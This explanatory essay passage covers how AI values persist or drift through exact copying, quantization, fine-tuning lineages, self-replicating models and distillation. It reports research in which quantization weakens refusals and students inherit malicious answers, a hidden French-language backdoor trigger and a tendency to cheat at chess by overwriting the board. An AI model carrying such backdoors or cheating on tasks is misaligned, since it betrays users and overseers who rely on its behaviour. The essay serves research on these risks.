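About 98.4% of such chains would therefore end with a file identical to the first. In the single-parent model of cultural decay, this means a fidelity of 0.999984 per copy, and half of all lineages would still be intact after about 43,000 copies. At birdsong's error rate, half would be lost within two to five generations.

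An uncaught copying error would probably not change the model's values subtly. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the highest exponent bit can turn 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶, which would most likely make the model produce noticeable nonsense.

If the operator also checks every copy against a 256-bit checksum of the first file, and copies again whenever the checksums differ, the expected number of undetected errors falls from 0.016 to roughly 10⁻⁷⁹. Other risks then matter more, such as a bug in the copying software or a mix-up between two files. The operator also has to keep the first file's checksum. If the operator instead computes a new checksum from the file received at each generation, later checks will miss any damage that occurred while that file was in storage.

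### Could stored values last for millions of years?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, extends this reasoning to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve complex values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to preserve values for that long.

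Writing preserves only a small part of what its author thought, so nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have said about dilemmas that later technology created. A stored mind, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time learning what its founders meant, could answer such questions. Error correction would protect the stored file from small faults, and copies in many places would protect it from earthquakes and fires. Redundancy can also protect the mind while it runs, if several machines perform each part of a calculation and pass on the most common result.

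Past regimes relied on people, who had their own goals and eventually died. AI systems that shared an institution's values could do all of its essential work instead. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, little short of an alien civilisation could overthrow it.

In reply to a reader's question, Finnveden estimated how much storage this would take for a petabyte of data, about 500 times the size of the trillion-weight file, kept for a billion years. Finnveden assumed an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which comes from ordinary computer memory and is probably too high for a system built to last. Once a day, the computer resets each bit to the majority value among its copies.

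| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any given bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | One or two million errors in the whole petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

To guard against larger accidents, Finnveden adds five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy. If the operators replace a lost copy within a day, the chance that at least one site always has the data is about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. Finnveden accepts that this would be a heavy burden if a civilisation stored everything this way, but considers it a small one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

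The arithmetic is correct, and the conclusion about storage seems sound as long as errors are independent and somebody keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. The argument about institutions is much less certain because it depends on developers being able to give an AI the values they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe this as an unsolved problem that people could probably solve with enough time. Exact copying doesn't help, because it preserves whatever values the first system has, including any that its developers gave it by mistake.

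### Changes that error correction does not prevent

The Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also describes the main limit of digital error correction, which guarantees correct storage and execution but "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". For example, an agent that asks before deleting anything and can update its own weights might read a thousand complaints about needless questions, learn from them and stop asking. It would lose the value even though every bit was stored correctly and every calculation was right.

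How serious this is depends on whether an AI's values can be separated from the rest of its thinking. If its goals were stored in a separate file, an operator could protect that file and let everything else change. Human values, however, seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and the report acknowledges that AGI might be similar. Today's language models seem closer to the human case, because each disposition depends on many weights. Even a separate goal file would not be entirely safe, because goals refer to concepts, and an AI's concepts can change. If an AI came to count something as deleted only when no backup exists, an instruction to ask before deleting would cover fewer cases, even though its wording stayed the same.

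Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose several ways for an institution to limit drift:

- **Resetting.** Operators can often return a system to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, they can start a fresh copy and tell it only what it needs to know.
- **Redundancy.** Several copies can judge the same question after hearing the evidence in different orders, and the majority decides.
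- **Supervision and testing.** Copies that have learned less can check the work of those that have learned more, and testers can put a system through simulated crises.

Resetting is easy with current language models, whose weights normally stay fixed during use, but it discards whatever the system has learned, so an agent that has spent months on a research project can't be reset every morning. Testing can also miss a system that behaves badly only on inputs testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to recognise. For such cases, the Forethought report suggests close supervision and tools for reading a system's internal computations.

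Redundancy works well against random drift but less well against shared flaws. Copies with identical weights have identical weaknesses, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead most of the others, and a vote will then confirm the mistake. Presenting the evidence in different orders may expose some of these cases. As a last resort, an institution could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy. That might keep the values stable, but it would prevent the institution from finding out if they were wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. Their estimate concerns institutions and minds that do not exist yet, and it deserves much less confidence than the 99.99% for storage.

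Formation Research, which works on the risks of lock-in, accepts the claim about error correction and treats the resulting stability as a danger. It proposes adding random noise to the weights of a system that has locked in something undesirable, or restarting the system regularly. It acknowledges that noise would probably make the system worse at everything else. A restart might interrupt the system's control long enough for others to step in, but returning to saved weights would also restore the same values, which is how an institution would keep its values fixed.

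### Why identical weights can behave differently

Two systems with identical weights can still act differently, most obviously when they receive different text. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured this effect on political opinions. They gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test, which turns responses to 62 statements into an economic and a social score between −10 and +10. For each version of a model, they sampled 300 combinations of wording, answer format, language (from a set of 14) and other details. The language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format all significantly affected the scores. Asking a model to reason in free text before answering also shifted its scores systematically. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but a single run of the questionnaire would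 be weak evidence of a lasting disposition.

Two perfect copies can also act differently by chance, because models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. If a model has a 90% chance of asking before it deletes a file, one copy will ask and the other won't in 18% of paired trials (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) removes this randomness. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) used greedy decoding to generate replies to 100 prompts twice from the same weights. Every pair of replies was identical for both models in this check.

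The same weights can produce different text on different machines, even under greedy decoding, because the machines round intermediate results and may add numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

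Such differences don't necessarily change how a model behaves on average. Kaya ran the same 16-bit weights of two models in two programs and compared how often each model complied with harmful or manipulative requests. The rates differed between programs by 2.5 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant.

### Rounded copies

Many people who run a model on a laptop or phone use a quantized copy, in which each weight is stored in fewer bits. A typical 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 64 and allows each group 16 evenly spaced values. If the weights in a group range from −0.08 to 0.07, the allowed values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. The file also records the spacing and starting point for each group, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. The two-terabyte file shrinks to about 0.56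 terabytes.

Quantization introduces copying errors that an operator accepts in exchange for a smaller file. These errors need not accumulate from one copy to the next, because once the weights are on the 4-bit grid, further copies can be exact, and rounding to the same grid again changes nothing. But the lost detail can't be recovered from the smaller file, and every copy of that file has the same errors.

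Kaya tested what this does to refusals in three small chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). A tendency to refuse harmful requests across many situations counts as a value here, though a refusal rate on one set of prompts measures only part of it. In one test, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer already written, and measured how often they continued into harmful content. In the other, Kaya gave them 400 jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get around refusals, with no part of the answer already written.

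How faithful the 8-bit copies appeared depended heavily on the measure. In the first test, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' replies matched the original's word for word, and an AI judge changed its verdict on whether a reply was harmful for 3% to 10% of prompts. But changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, and no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points. As far as the test could detect, the copies kept the original models' refusal rates.

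Two of the three models changed more at 4 bits, in opposite directions. The quantized Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. The quantized Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

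A change in refusals after rounding could come from the particular rounding errors, or from any errors of that size. To find out which, Kaya made versions of the two affected models with random errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding, and other versions with the sign of each rounding error reversed. The table compares them with several real formats. Each figure is the change from the 16-bit original, in percentage points.

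| Version | Qwen2.5-3B: continues a harmful answer | Llama-3.2-3B: complies with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ, a 4-bit method that uses sample text to guide the rounding | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M, a roughly 4-bit format for another program | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror image of the standard 4-bit errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |

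The random versions moved in both directions and averaged close to zero. The mirror images moved the opposite way from the real 4-bit copies, though neither mirror result was significant on its own. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the specific pattern of rounding errors. This also counts against using noise to loosen a lock-in, because nobody could predict which way it would shift a given value.

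Halving the rounding errors in Llama still reduced its compliance by 5.8 points, although its score on a standard test of text prediction barely changed. The evidence is limited because the models are small, most replies hit a length limit, and Kaya was the only human rater. Kaya's labels for Qwen2.5-3B gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, covered more formats, with 51 combinations of model and bit width across six models. According to an AI judge, refusal rates changed by no more than 3 points in GGUF files with about 4 bits or more, but by up to 8 points at 3 bits and 16 points at 2 bits. Two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, changed refusal rates by up to 57 and 51 points. The GPTQ version of a one-billion-weight Llama model scored 68 points lower on a more direct measure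 of refusal but 8 points higher on text quality, so a check of text quality alone would have missed the drop in refusals.

The two sets of results partly conflict. Kadadekar found that GPTQ made Llama-3.2-3B refuse 21 points less often, but Kaya found that it made the same model comply with jailbreaks 5 points less often. Both results could be right, because they used different prompts and probably different files, each with its own rounding errors. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a copy will refuse, and anyone who makes a 4-bit copy has to test it against the original.

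Political opinions may be less sensitive to quantization. Debevc and colleagues ran their questionnaire at three levels of quantization and found that it did not significantly affect the scores. However, they varied the order and labels of the answers so that a model answering at random would average at the centre of the political compass. A copy so badly damaged that it answered at random could therefore receive a politically moderate score.

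### Fine-tuned copies and their family trees

Many public models are fine-tuned copies of earlier ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced this descent through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One family began with a language model from IBM and grew to 147 models over five generations. The original had 18 direct descendants, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Some families were nearly 40 generations deep.

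Laufer and colleagues looked at the descriptions that developers attach to their models, including the licence, the supported languages, the task and the text of the documentation. They did not measure values or compare weights. The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and the task in 23%. They call these changes mutations, but most are probably deliberate, and a licence can change without any change to the weights.

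The changes also had a clear direction. Laufer and colleagues compared the full descriptions of fine-tuned models and found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed independently in 15% of cases, it would match its parent 85% of the time, but two siblings would match only about 72% of the time, because either could have changed. Developers apparently changed their copies in similar ways. Licences tended to become more permissive, lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone, and documentation fell to about half the parent's length.

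If values changed in the same way, a thousand developers who each started from a perfect copy could all move the model's values in the same direction. For example, most of them might want a model that refuses less. These data cannot show whether that has happened, because model descriptions rarely include much about behavior.

The family trees rely on what developers report. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, note that naming a parent model is optional and that nobody verifies the claim, so they looked for evidence of ancestry in the models' behaviour. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and its descendants partly inherit this. Using these traces, they identified the correct parent 74% of the time in 25 small family trees they built themselves, compared with about 17% for random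 guessing in most of the trees. The method requires knowing which tasks the developers trained on, and it measures how well models fit task data, not their values. But the result shows that the effects of an ancestor's training can survive further fine-tuning. Ogawa and colleagues also cite evidence that weaknesses persist, since adversarial prompts designed to exploit an original model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models.

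## An experiment with language models that copy themselves

The deepest family trees of public models run to about 40 generations, and nobody controlled what changed in them. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, followed much longer lineages under controlled conditions, using tiny models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. The study tests whether language models can evolve by natural selection, and is part of artificial life, a field that builds lifelike processes in computers. Evolution needs offspring that inherit small differences, so a model that only duplicates its weight file can't evolve. The experiments measured copying accuracy, stored text, answers to factual questions and skill at a simple game, but not values.

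### A text genome that each generation relearns

In the first design, each organism is a small language model that inherits a text, its genome. A computer runs this text as a program that sets up a new model and trains it to memorise the same text. When prompted, the trained model writes the genome out one character at a time, and this output becomes the genome of its offspring. Because the model picks each character partly at random, it occasionally writes a wrong one, and these sampling errors are the mutations. An organism can copy itself more accurately only by memorising its genome better.

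The simplest version copied itself fairly well. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies. All the others failed to reproduce, because almost any change to working code breaks it. Hintze then added some text that the program ignores, and found that harmless errors can be inherited. In one offspring, "ever" in this text became "evs.", and all 20 of its own offspring had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

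To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, which reproduced itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Its genome included 48 short lines, or genes, that together set features such as the network's size and how much it learned from each training step. Damage to a gene shifted these settings slightly but did not break the program. Every organism had the same computing budget, which it divided between its own training and producing offspring. The next generation consisted of 100 offspring drawn at random from all those produced. Organisms that copied accurately left more working descendants, and those that used less computing for training left more offspring overall.

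The rate of exact copying rose to 92% within 16 generations. The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms were viable. Two mutations produced most of the improvement. Each disabled two genes by deleting a line break. One made the network wider, and the other made it learn faster. The ancestor made 2 exact copies in 24 attempts, an organism with the first mutation made 12 in 21, and an organism with both made 21 in 25. All 88 viable organisms in the last generation had both mutations. Selection raised copying fidelity in this experiment, whereas the models of cultural evolution mostly treat fidelity as a fixed number.

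The result depended on how parents were selected. In an earlier run, Hintze chose the parents that used the fewest resources to replicate, regardless of whether their offspring worked. One mutant used very few because it barely trained its network, and it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### What happened to text that nobody selected

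Hintze also followed three single lineages, keeping the fittest of a few offspring at each step. Each lineage's genome also carried a table of 64 letters for playing a game, 100 facts, or a short story.

The 64 letters controlled an agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. This lineage was selected only on its game score. A random table handles about 47% of trials correctly, and the best table without memory handles 77.5%. The lineage passed that level within 8 steps and reached a perfect score at step 107. It could adapt this quickly because its genome, by design, made each new model change about four of the 64 letters per offspring while memorising everything else. Most of the variation therefore fell where it could help without breaking the program.

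In the second lineage, selection favoured accurate, efficient copying, and knowing the facts gave no advantage. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 fact lines had mutated, mostly in the question. One question, for example, included the phrase "Sporo played at Wimbledon". The model answered 84 of the original 100 questions correctly, down from all 100. Fidelity was 74% by wording and 84% by behaviour. If every line faced the same risk of mutation at every step, its chance of surviving a step unchanged was about 0.999, because 0.999³⁰⁰ is about 0.74. At that rate, half of the lines would have changed after about 690 steps. This figure comes from one lineage, and a different genome or training method could give a very different one.

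The third lineage carried an abridged version of Ambrose Bierce's story *Moxon's Master*, which the program copied but never used. The story lost its title and parts of words, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original. After 300 steps, a standard measure of difference in meaning, which is 0 for identical texts, had reached 0.25. Copying errors caused these changes, but selection favoured two deletions that cut the story from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, because a shorter genome takes fewer resources to copy.

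Parts of the copying machinery also decayed when selection did not depend on them. In the game lineage, a mutation at step 2 doubled the computation needed for most copies, but this did not affect selection because only the game score counted. At step 97, a mutation in the part of the program that varied the 64 letters left it unable to produce three of the twelve letters it had used.

### When the weights are the genome

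In the second design, offspring inherit their parent's weights without training. The weights still produce a text, but this text is now a program that copies the weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. The text also contains a table for the block-catching game. An error in writing the text affects only that organism and how it makes its offspring, whereas a change to the weights passes to its descendants.

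The ancestor had 10,761 weights and got half of the game's 80 trials right. Each additional correct trial raised an organism's expected number of offspring by 20% relative to the others. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

| Chance that a copy changes a given weight | Weights changed per copy, on average | Organisms viable at the end | Average score of viable organisms | Highest score of any population |
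|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a million | 1.08 | Most populations died out | 57% | 65% |
| 30 in a million | 0.32 | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 10 in a million | 0.11 | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in a million | 0.03 | 75% | 57% | 68% |

At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, as did 12 at the next rate down. Biologists call this process mutational meltdown. *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates* (Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022) divides it into three phases. First, harmful mutations build up until few or no individuals are free of them. Then the population repeatedly loses its least damaged individuals by chance and, without sex, cannot reassemble their genomes. Finally, the average individual leaves less than one surviving offspring, and the population collapses. Meltdown depends on these chance losses in a finite population, whereas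 the error threshold applies even to an infinitely large one.

In their model, a population has room for K individuals, each copy acquires μ new harmful mutations on average, and every mutation cuts reproduction by a share s. The expected number of individuals without any mutations settles at:

K × e^(−μ(1 − s)/s)

If this number is below 1, the population soon loses its last undamaged members. Suppose K is 100 and each mutation cuts reproduction by 10%. With 0.2 harmful mutations per copy, about 17 individuals remain undamaged. With one harmful mutation per copy, the expected number is 0.01, so meltdown begins almost at once. Hintze's populations differed from this model in their last phase, because survivors refilled all 100 places each generation until no viable organism remained.

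Most of the surviving populations improved slightly and then stalled. Their viable organisms scored 57% to 60% on average, and even the best population only came close to the limit for playing without memory. Hintze attributes this to random changes that affected both the copying program and the game table. The program made up about 70% of the text, so a change to the weights that altered the text was more likely to damage the program than to improve the game. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with the perfect player of the first design doesn't isolate this cause, because that lineage also had a different way of choosing parents and Hintze tested 20 offspring at every step.

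The remaining outcome was freezing. In 12 populations at the highest rate, every offspring had exactly the same weights as its parent for 20 generations. Nearly every viable organism in these populations now wrote a two-character change that made the computer skip the instruction to mutate the weights. The same change arose independently in all 12 populations. It did not raise an organism's game score, but none of the organism's offspring suffered a lethal mutation, so its descendants took over.

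### Why selection lowers mutation rates

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage that makes fewer of them leaves more healthy descendants. In *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate*, Lynch (2016) and colleagues set out the size of this advantage. The disadvantage of a gene that raises the mutation rate is the product of three quantities: the number of extra harmful mutations per generation (ΔU), the harm that each one does (s), and the number of generations for which it stays linked to the gene. Without sex, selection takes about 1/s generations to remove a mutation, which gives:

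ΔU × s × (1/s) = ΔU

The advantage of avoiding harmful mutations doesn't depend on their severity, because a mild one does less harm per generation but lasts longer. A variant that avoids 0.05 harmful mutations per copy therefore gains an advantage of about 5%. Sexual reproduction weakens this effect by at least 80% because it separates genes from the mutations they cause. Hintze's replicators reproduce asexually, so the full effect applies to them.

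Helpful mutations favor a higher mutation rate, but they usually appear too late to preserve it. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied self-copying programs in a virtual world. Over about 15,000 generations, populations adapted best at a fixed rate of about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. When the rate could evolve, it ended far below that level whether it started above or below it, and the populations adapted much less. In direct contests, organisms that did not mutate drove those with the best long-term rate extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations each. The non-mutating organisms had an immediate advantage and won before any useful mutation could appear.

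The outcome depended on the fitness landscape. On smooth landscapes, where small steps could lead steadily upwards, populations evolved mutation rates close to the long-term best. On rugged ones, helpful changes took much longer to appear, and lineages with fewer mutations spread in the meantime. A program in which most changes are fatal probably has a very rugged landscape, so Hintze's replicators were likely candidates for freezing.

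### Why organisms stop at a floor

No known organism copies its DNA perfectly, even though selection pushes mutation rates down. According to the drift-barrier hypothesis, each further improvement in accuracy brings a smaller advantage, until chance in which individuals reproduce outweighs it. Lynch and colleagues express the condition for a population without sex as follows, where U is the number of harmful mutations per copy, λ is the share of them that a new variant prevents, and N is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects the population:

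λ × U < 1/N

Once this holds, selection can no longer reliably favour the better copier. In a population of a million, selection can reliably favour a variant that prevents 10% of harmful mutations only if U is above 0.00001. Mutations that damage the machinery for copying and repairing DNA are probably also more common than those that improve it, which pushes the mutation rate back up.

The hypothesis predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger populations, and biologists broadly observe this. Lynch and colleagues compared bacteria, other single-celled organisms and multicellular species, and found that effective population size statistically accounted for 86% of the variation in mutations per generation in protein-coding DNA, on a logarithmic scale. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, call the hypothesis the dominant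 theory but stress how much variation it leaves unexplained. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* reports that the mutation rate in baker's yeast is more than 3,000 times the estimated drift barrier. If that estimate is even roughly right, something other than the drift barrier must keep the rate that high.

Biologists agree that mutation rates have a floor but not on what sets it. One possible explanation is that careful copying could take time and energy that an organism needs for other things. Lafond and colleagues find well-supported examples of this only in RNA viruses. Lynch and colleagues doubt that it matters much in cells, where copying the whole genome generally takes less than 1% of the energy budget. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) treats both explanations as open for animals.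 Animal mutation rates per generation mostly lie within a factor of ten of each other, even though the species live very differently.

### Why a program can reach zero

These obstacles need not stop a program that copies files. An organism refines its copying machinery in small steps, whereas a program can drop the mutation step entirely, which makes λ equal to 1 and the advantage equal to U. Skipping an instruction requires no extra resources, and the computer already copies the rest of the file exactly.

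The arithmetic may also explain why Hintze reports freezing only at the highest mutation rate. In a population of 100, chance outweighs an advantage of less than about 1%. If we guess that one weight change in ten is harmful, switching mutation off would give an advantage of about 11% at the highest rate but only 0.3% at the lowest. The change that switches mutation off would also arise less often at low rates.

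A mutation rate of zero also differs from a very low one because a lineage can't mutate its way back from zero. Lafond and colleagues describe a population of *E. coli* whose mutation rate rose 150-fold after about 25,000 generations in the laboratory. Within roughly another 10,000 generations, two further mutations had each halved it. A frozen replicator can't make either kind of change, so its mutation rate stays at zero unless somebody intervenes, for instance by editing or retraining it.

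Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero. All 80 further populations, 20 at each mutation rate, died out. Some melted down, and others had too few offspring that differed from their parents. At the lowest mutation rate, about 97% of offspring are exact copies by chance, and the rule would sterilise all of them. Even at the highest rate, it would sterilise about a third. The experiment shows that a total ban fails, but a milder penalty might still keep a population alive and changing.

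Freezing protects a lineage from meltdown but leaves it unable to adapt. Mawass, Matheson and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations*, call this shortage of beneficial mutations mutational drought. They calculate that drought contributes almost as much as meltdown to the decline of small populations in a stable environment, and usually more in a changing one. Their model describes animals that reproduce sexually, but a frozen replicator is an extreme case of the same problem because it has no new mutations at all. If the rules of the block-catching game changed, the replicator would keep playing by the old ones.

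### What this suggests about values

The models in the weight experiment had 10,761 weights. A model with a trillion weights has about a hundred million times as many, and large models may tolerate random changes much better. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that randomly changing all the weights of a large pretrained model can substantially improve it at particular tasks, often while making it worse at others. A follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), suggests that such improvements are common only for some abilities. Across 18 models, about 20% of the altered versions selected for a second test counted as improved on a maths task, but only 1.3% on nine other behaviours. Meltdown might therefore be slower in a large model, at least for some of its abilities.

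Hintze's weight experiment also used only one mutation method, which changed weights without regard to what they did. In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025), by contrast, networks generate the changes to their own copies and can learn how much variation to add. Hintze leaves open whether some design could avoid both meltdown and freezing. The evidence for the text genome is more limited still, because it comes from one main population and three single lineages. Hintze also trained an offspring on the output of a real language model, and the offspring acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

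Applying these results to values is inference by analogy. Suppose agents pass on the rule "ask before deleting anything" with some copying error, and operators keep whichever agents finish the most tasks. If the rule had no effect on that score, it would probably decay as the fact lines did, slowly and in no particular direction. But asking takes time, so agents that had lost the rule might score slightly better. Selection would then work against the rule, as it did against the length of the story, and remove it faster than copying error alone could.

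Developers do test their models for some values, and selection acts on those values to the extent that the tests detect them. A test that covers only deleting files would do little to protect the same rule for database records. Drift in the untested part could go unnoticed for a long time, much as the game lineage kept its high scores while its copies became twice as expensive.

If the operators duplicated weight files exactly instead, an unselected value would neither decay nor improve, whether or not anybody had looked at it.

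## Distillation: what a student model inherits from its teacher

Distillation is less exact than copying a weight file, because the student has to learn the teacher's behaviour from examples. In experiments, students have missed much of their teachers' knowledge, but some have still picked up a preference that was never mentioned in their training data.

### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

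In the simplest method, a developer gives the teacher thousands of prompts, saves the answers and discards any that fail a check. At each point in the saved text, the student gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher wrote more likely. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) calls this hard-label distillation.

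Soft-label distillation instead uses the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the possible next tokens. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln[p(v) ÷ q(v)]

The divergence D is zero only when the teacher's and student's probabilities match. Suppose the teacher would ask before deleting an old log file 90% of the time. If the student would ask 50% of the time, D is 0.37, and D shrinks as the student's rate approaches 90%.

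One sampled answer would probably show the teacher asking, and would leave out the other 10%. Estimating the 90% to within about three percentage points takes about a hundred samples of the same situation, whereas the full probabilities give it in a single example. Keeping the full probabilities takes a lot of storage, because each position needs a value for every token in the vocabulary, and the smaller models that Tang and colleagues used have 50,304 tokens. Some developers therefore keep only the teacher's few most likely tokens at each position.

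Full probabilities also include words the teacher never wrote. A teacher that prefers bears may give "bear" a slightly higher probability in a sentence about the weather. A filter that searches the text for bears finds nothing, but the student still trains on the higher probability. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal names from the calculation, students still acquired some of the teacher's preference for bears, but much less.

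### Preferences in lists of numbers

Filtering can fail even when the student is trained only on text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their main version of the owl experiment, the prompted teacher continues lists such as "192, 437, 362", and the filter keeps only correctly formatted numbers. The student fine-tuned on these numbers often names the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

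*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights, the effect appeared for only four animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect also appeared when teachers wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

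Cloud and colleagues checked whether the trait was visible in the data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that neither AI judges nor the other methods they tried could identify it. Shuffling the numbers across answers kept every number but destroyed their order, and this sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. The signal in that model seems to have been mostly in the sequences, not in a few telltale numbers.

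The same procedure can pass on harmful behaviour. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, using teachers prompted to prefer an animal or to be malicious. They measured how often students named the animal or gave answers that counted as misaligned.

| Model and trait | Before training | After training on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% |
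| Qwen, prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen, prefers cats | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama, prefers owls | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama, malicious answers | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The averages hide large differences between runs. For owls in Llama, the standard deviation was 22.5 points, larger than the average. A favourite animal is also a very weak example of a value. Malicious answers are a better one, and for Qwen their rate varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

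Results also depend on how researchers ask about a preference, because direct questions can miss it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* uses 50 direct, neutral questions, each asked 100 times. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

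### Skills, triggers and cheating

A single sentence in a prompt can produce a love of owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, asked whether more complex traits could pass through unrelated data as well. They trained or modified four kinds of teacher:

- The first had learned to predict the output of a small random neural network, which turns four whole numbers into four others.
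- Another had become good at counting letters.
- The third had a backdoor and answered in French if the prompt contained a female name.
- The last cheated at chess, in a test where the model can beat its opponent only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board.

The students for the first two skills trained on word lists or answers to ordinary instructions, after a filter had removed anything related to the task. The other students trained only on number sequences.

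| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the random network (share of variation explained) | 92% | 38% | 27% for a simple linear formula |
| Counts letters correctly | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% for the student of an ordinary teacher |
| Answers in French after a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a male name |
| Tries to cheat at chess | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | At most 7.3% for students of other teachers |

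Every student fell well short of its teacher. Fine-tuning only the network's attention layers raised the letter-counting student to 59.8%, so these figures depend a good deal on the setup. The chess result is the most relevant to values, because it concerns what a model is inclined to do. It comes from three students with 64 games each, and the original model already tried to cheat in 10.9% of games.

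Three of the four students in the table trained on the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens, and the letter-counting student trained on sampled text. For the random network, Dubiński and colleagues also trained a student on sampled text, and it learned the format of the answers but not the skill. All of its answers had the correct format of four whole numbers, compared with 0.1% of the original model's, but it explained none of the variation.

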